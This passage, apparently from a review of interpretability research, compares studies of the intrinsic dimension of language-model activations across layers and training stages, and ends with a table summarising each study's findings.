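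Zhang and colleagues interpret the low dimension as a sign of abstraction, which is how Cheng and colleagues interpret a high one. To support their interpretation, Zhang and colleagues gave the models patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. In the middle layers, activations for the two vocabularies became more alike, and a classifier trained on one vocabulary became better at recognising the rules in the other. Information about the particular words became harder to recover. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent the rules, but it doesn't depend on the dimension estimate.

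The layer patterns may differ because the point clouds were sampled differently. Successive steps of one solution share most of their context, and solutions to arithmetic problems repeat many digits and symbols, whereas Cheng and colleagues used unrelated passages. Running one estimator on both kinds of cloud in the same model would show whether the choice of activations, rather than the task of reasoning, produces a dip instead of a peak. It would also show whether abstraction consistently raises or lowers dimension.

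### The evidence side by side

| Study | Training stage | Direction of dimension | Outcome and timing | Global comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More*, RoBERTa and GPT-2 | Fine-tuning on one kind of text | Down on that text | No performance outcome; before and after only | No |
| *Less is More*, modular addition | Training from scratch | Up, then down if the model generalises | Validation accuracy starts to rise at the same time | No |
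| *Less is More*, dialogue tracking | Supervised fine-tuning | Down, then level | Accuracy levels off at about the same time | No |
| *Less is More*, emotion classification | Supervised fine-tuning | Down, then up | Validation loss rises at the same time; weighted F1 falls about one epoch later | No |
| Yin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Instruction tuning | Up | Accuracy rises at the same time | No; each neighbourhood covers half of the cloud |
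| Lee and colleagues, Pythia | Pretraining | Down shortly before step 1,000, then different across layers | Test scores start to rise at about the same time | Yes; principal components also change near step 1,000 |
| Baroni and colleagues, six models | Already trained | Higher for more complex grammar, at some layers | Higher surprisal for the same sentences | None in the main analysis |
| Joshi and colleagues, 28 models | Already trained | Up, then down across layers | Confident answers begin at or just after the peak | None among the three estimators |
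| Zhang and colleagues, five models | Already trained | Down in the middle layers | Rules become easier to recover at similar layers | None in the main analysis |
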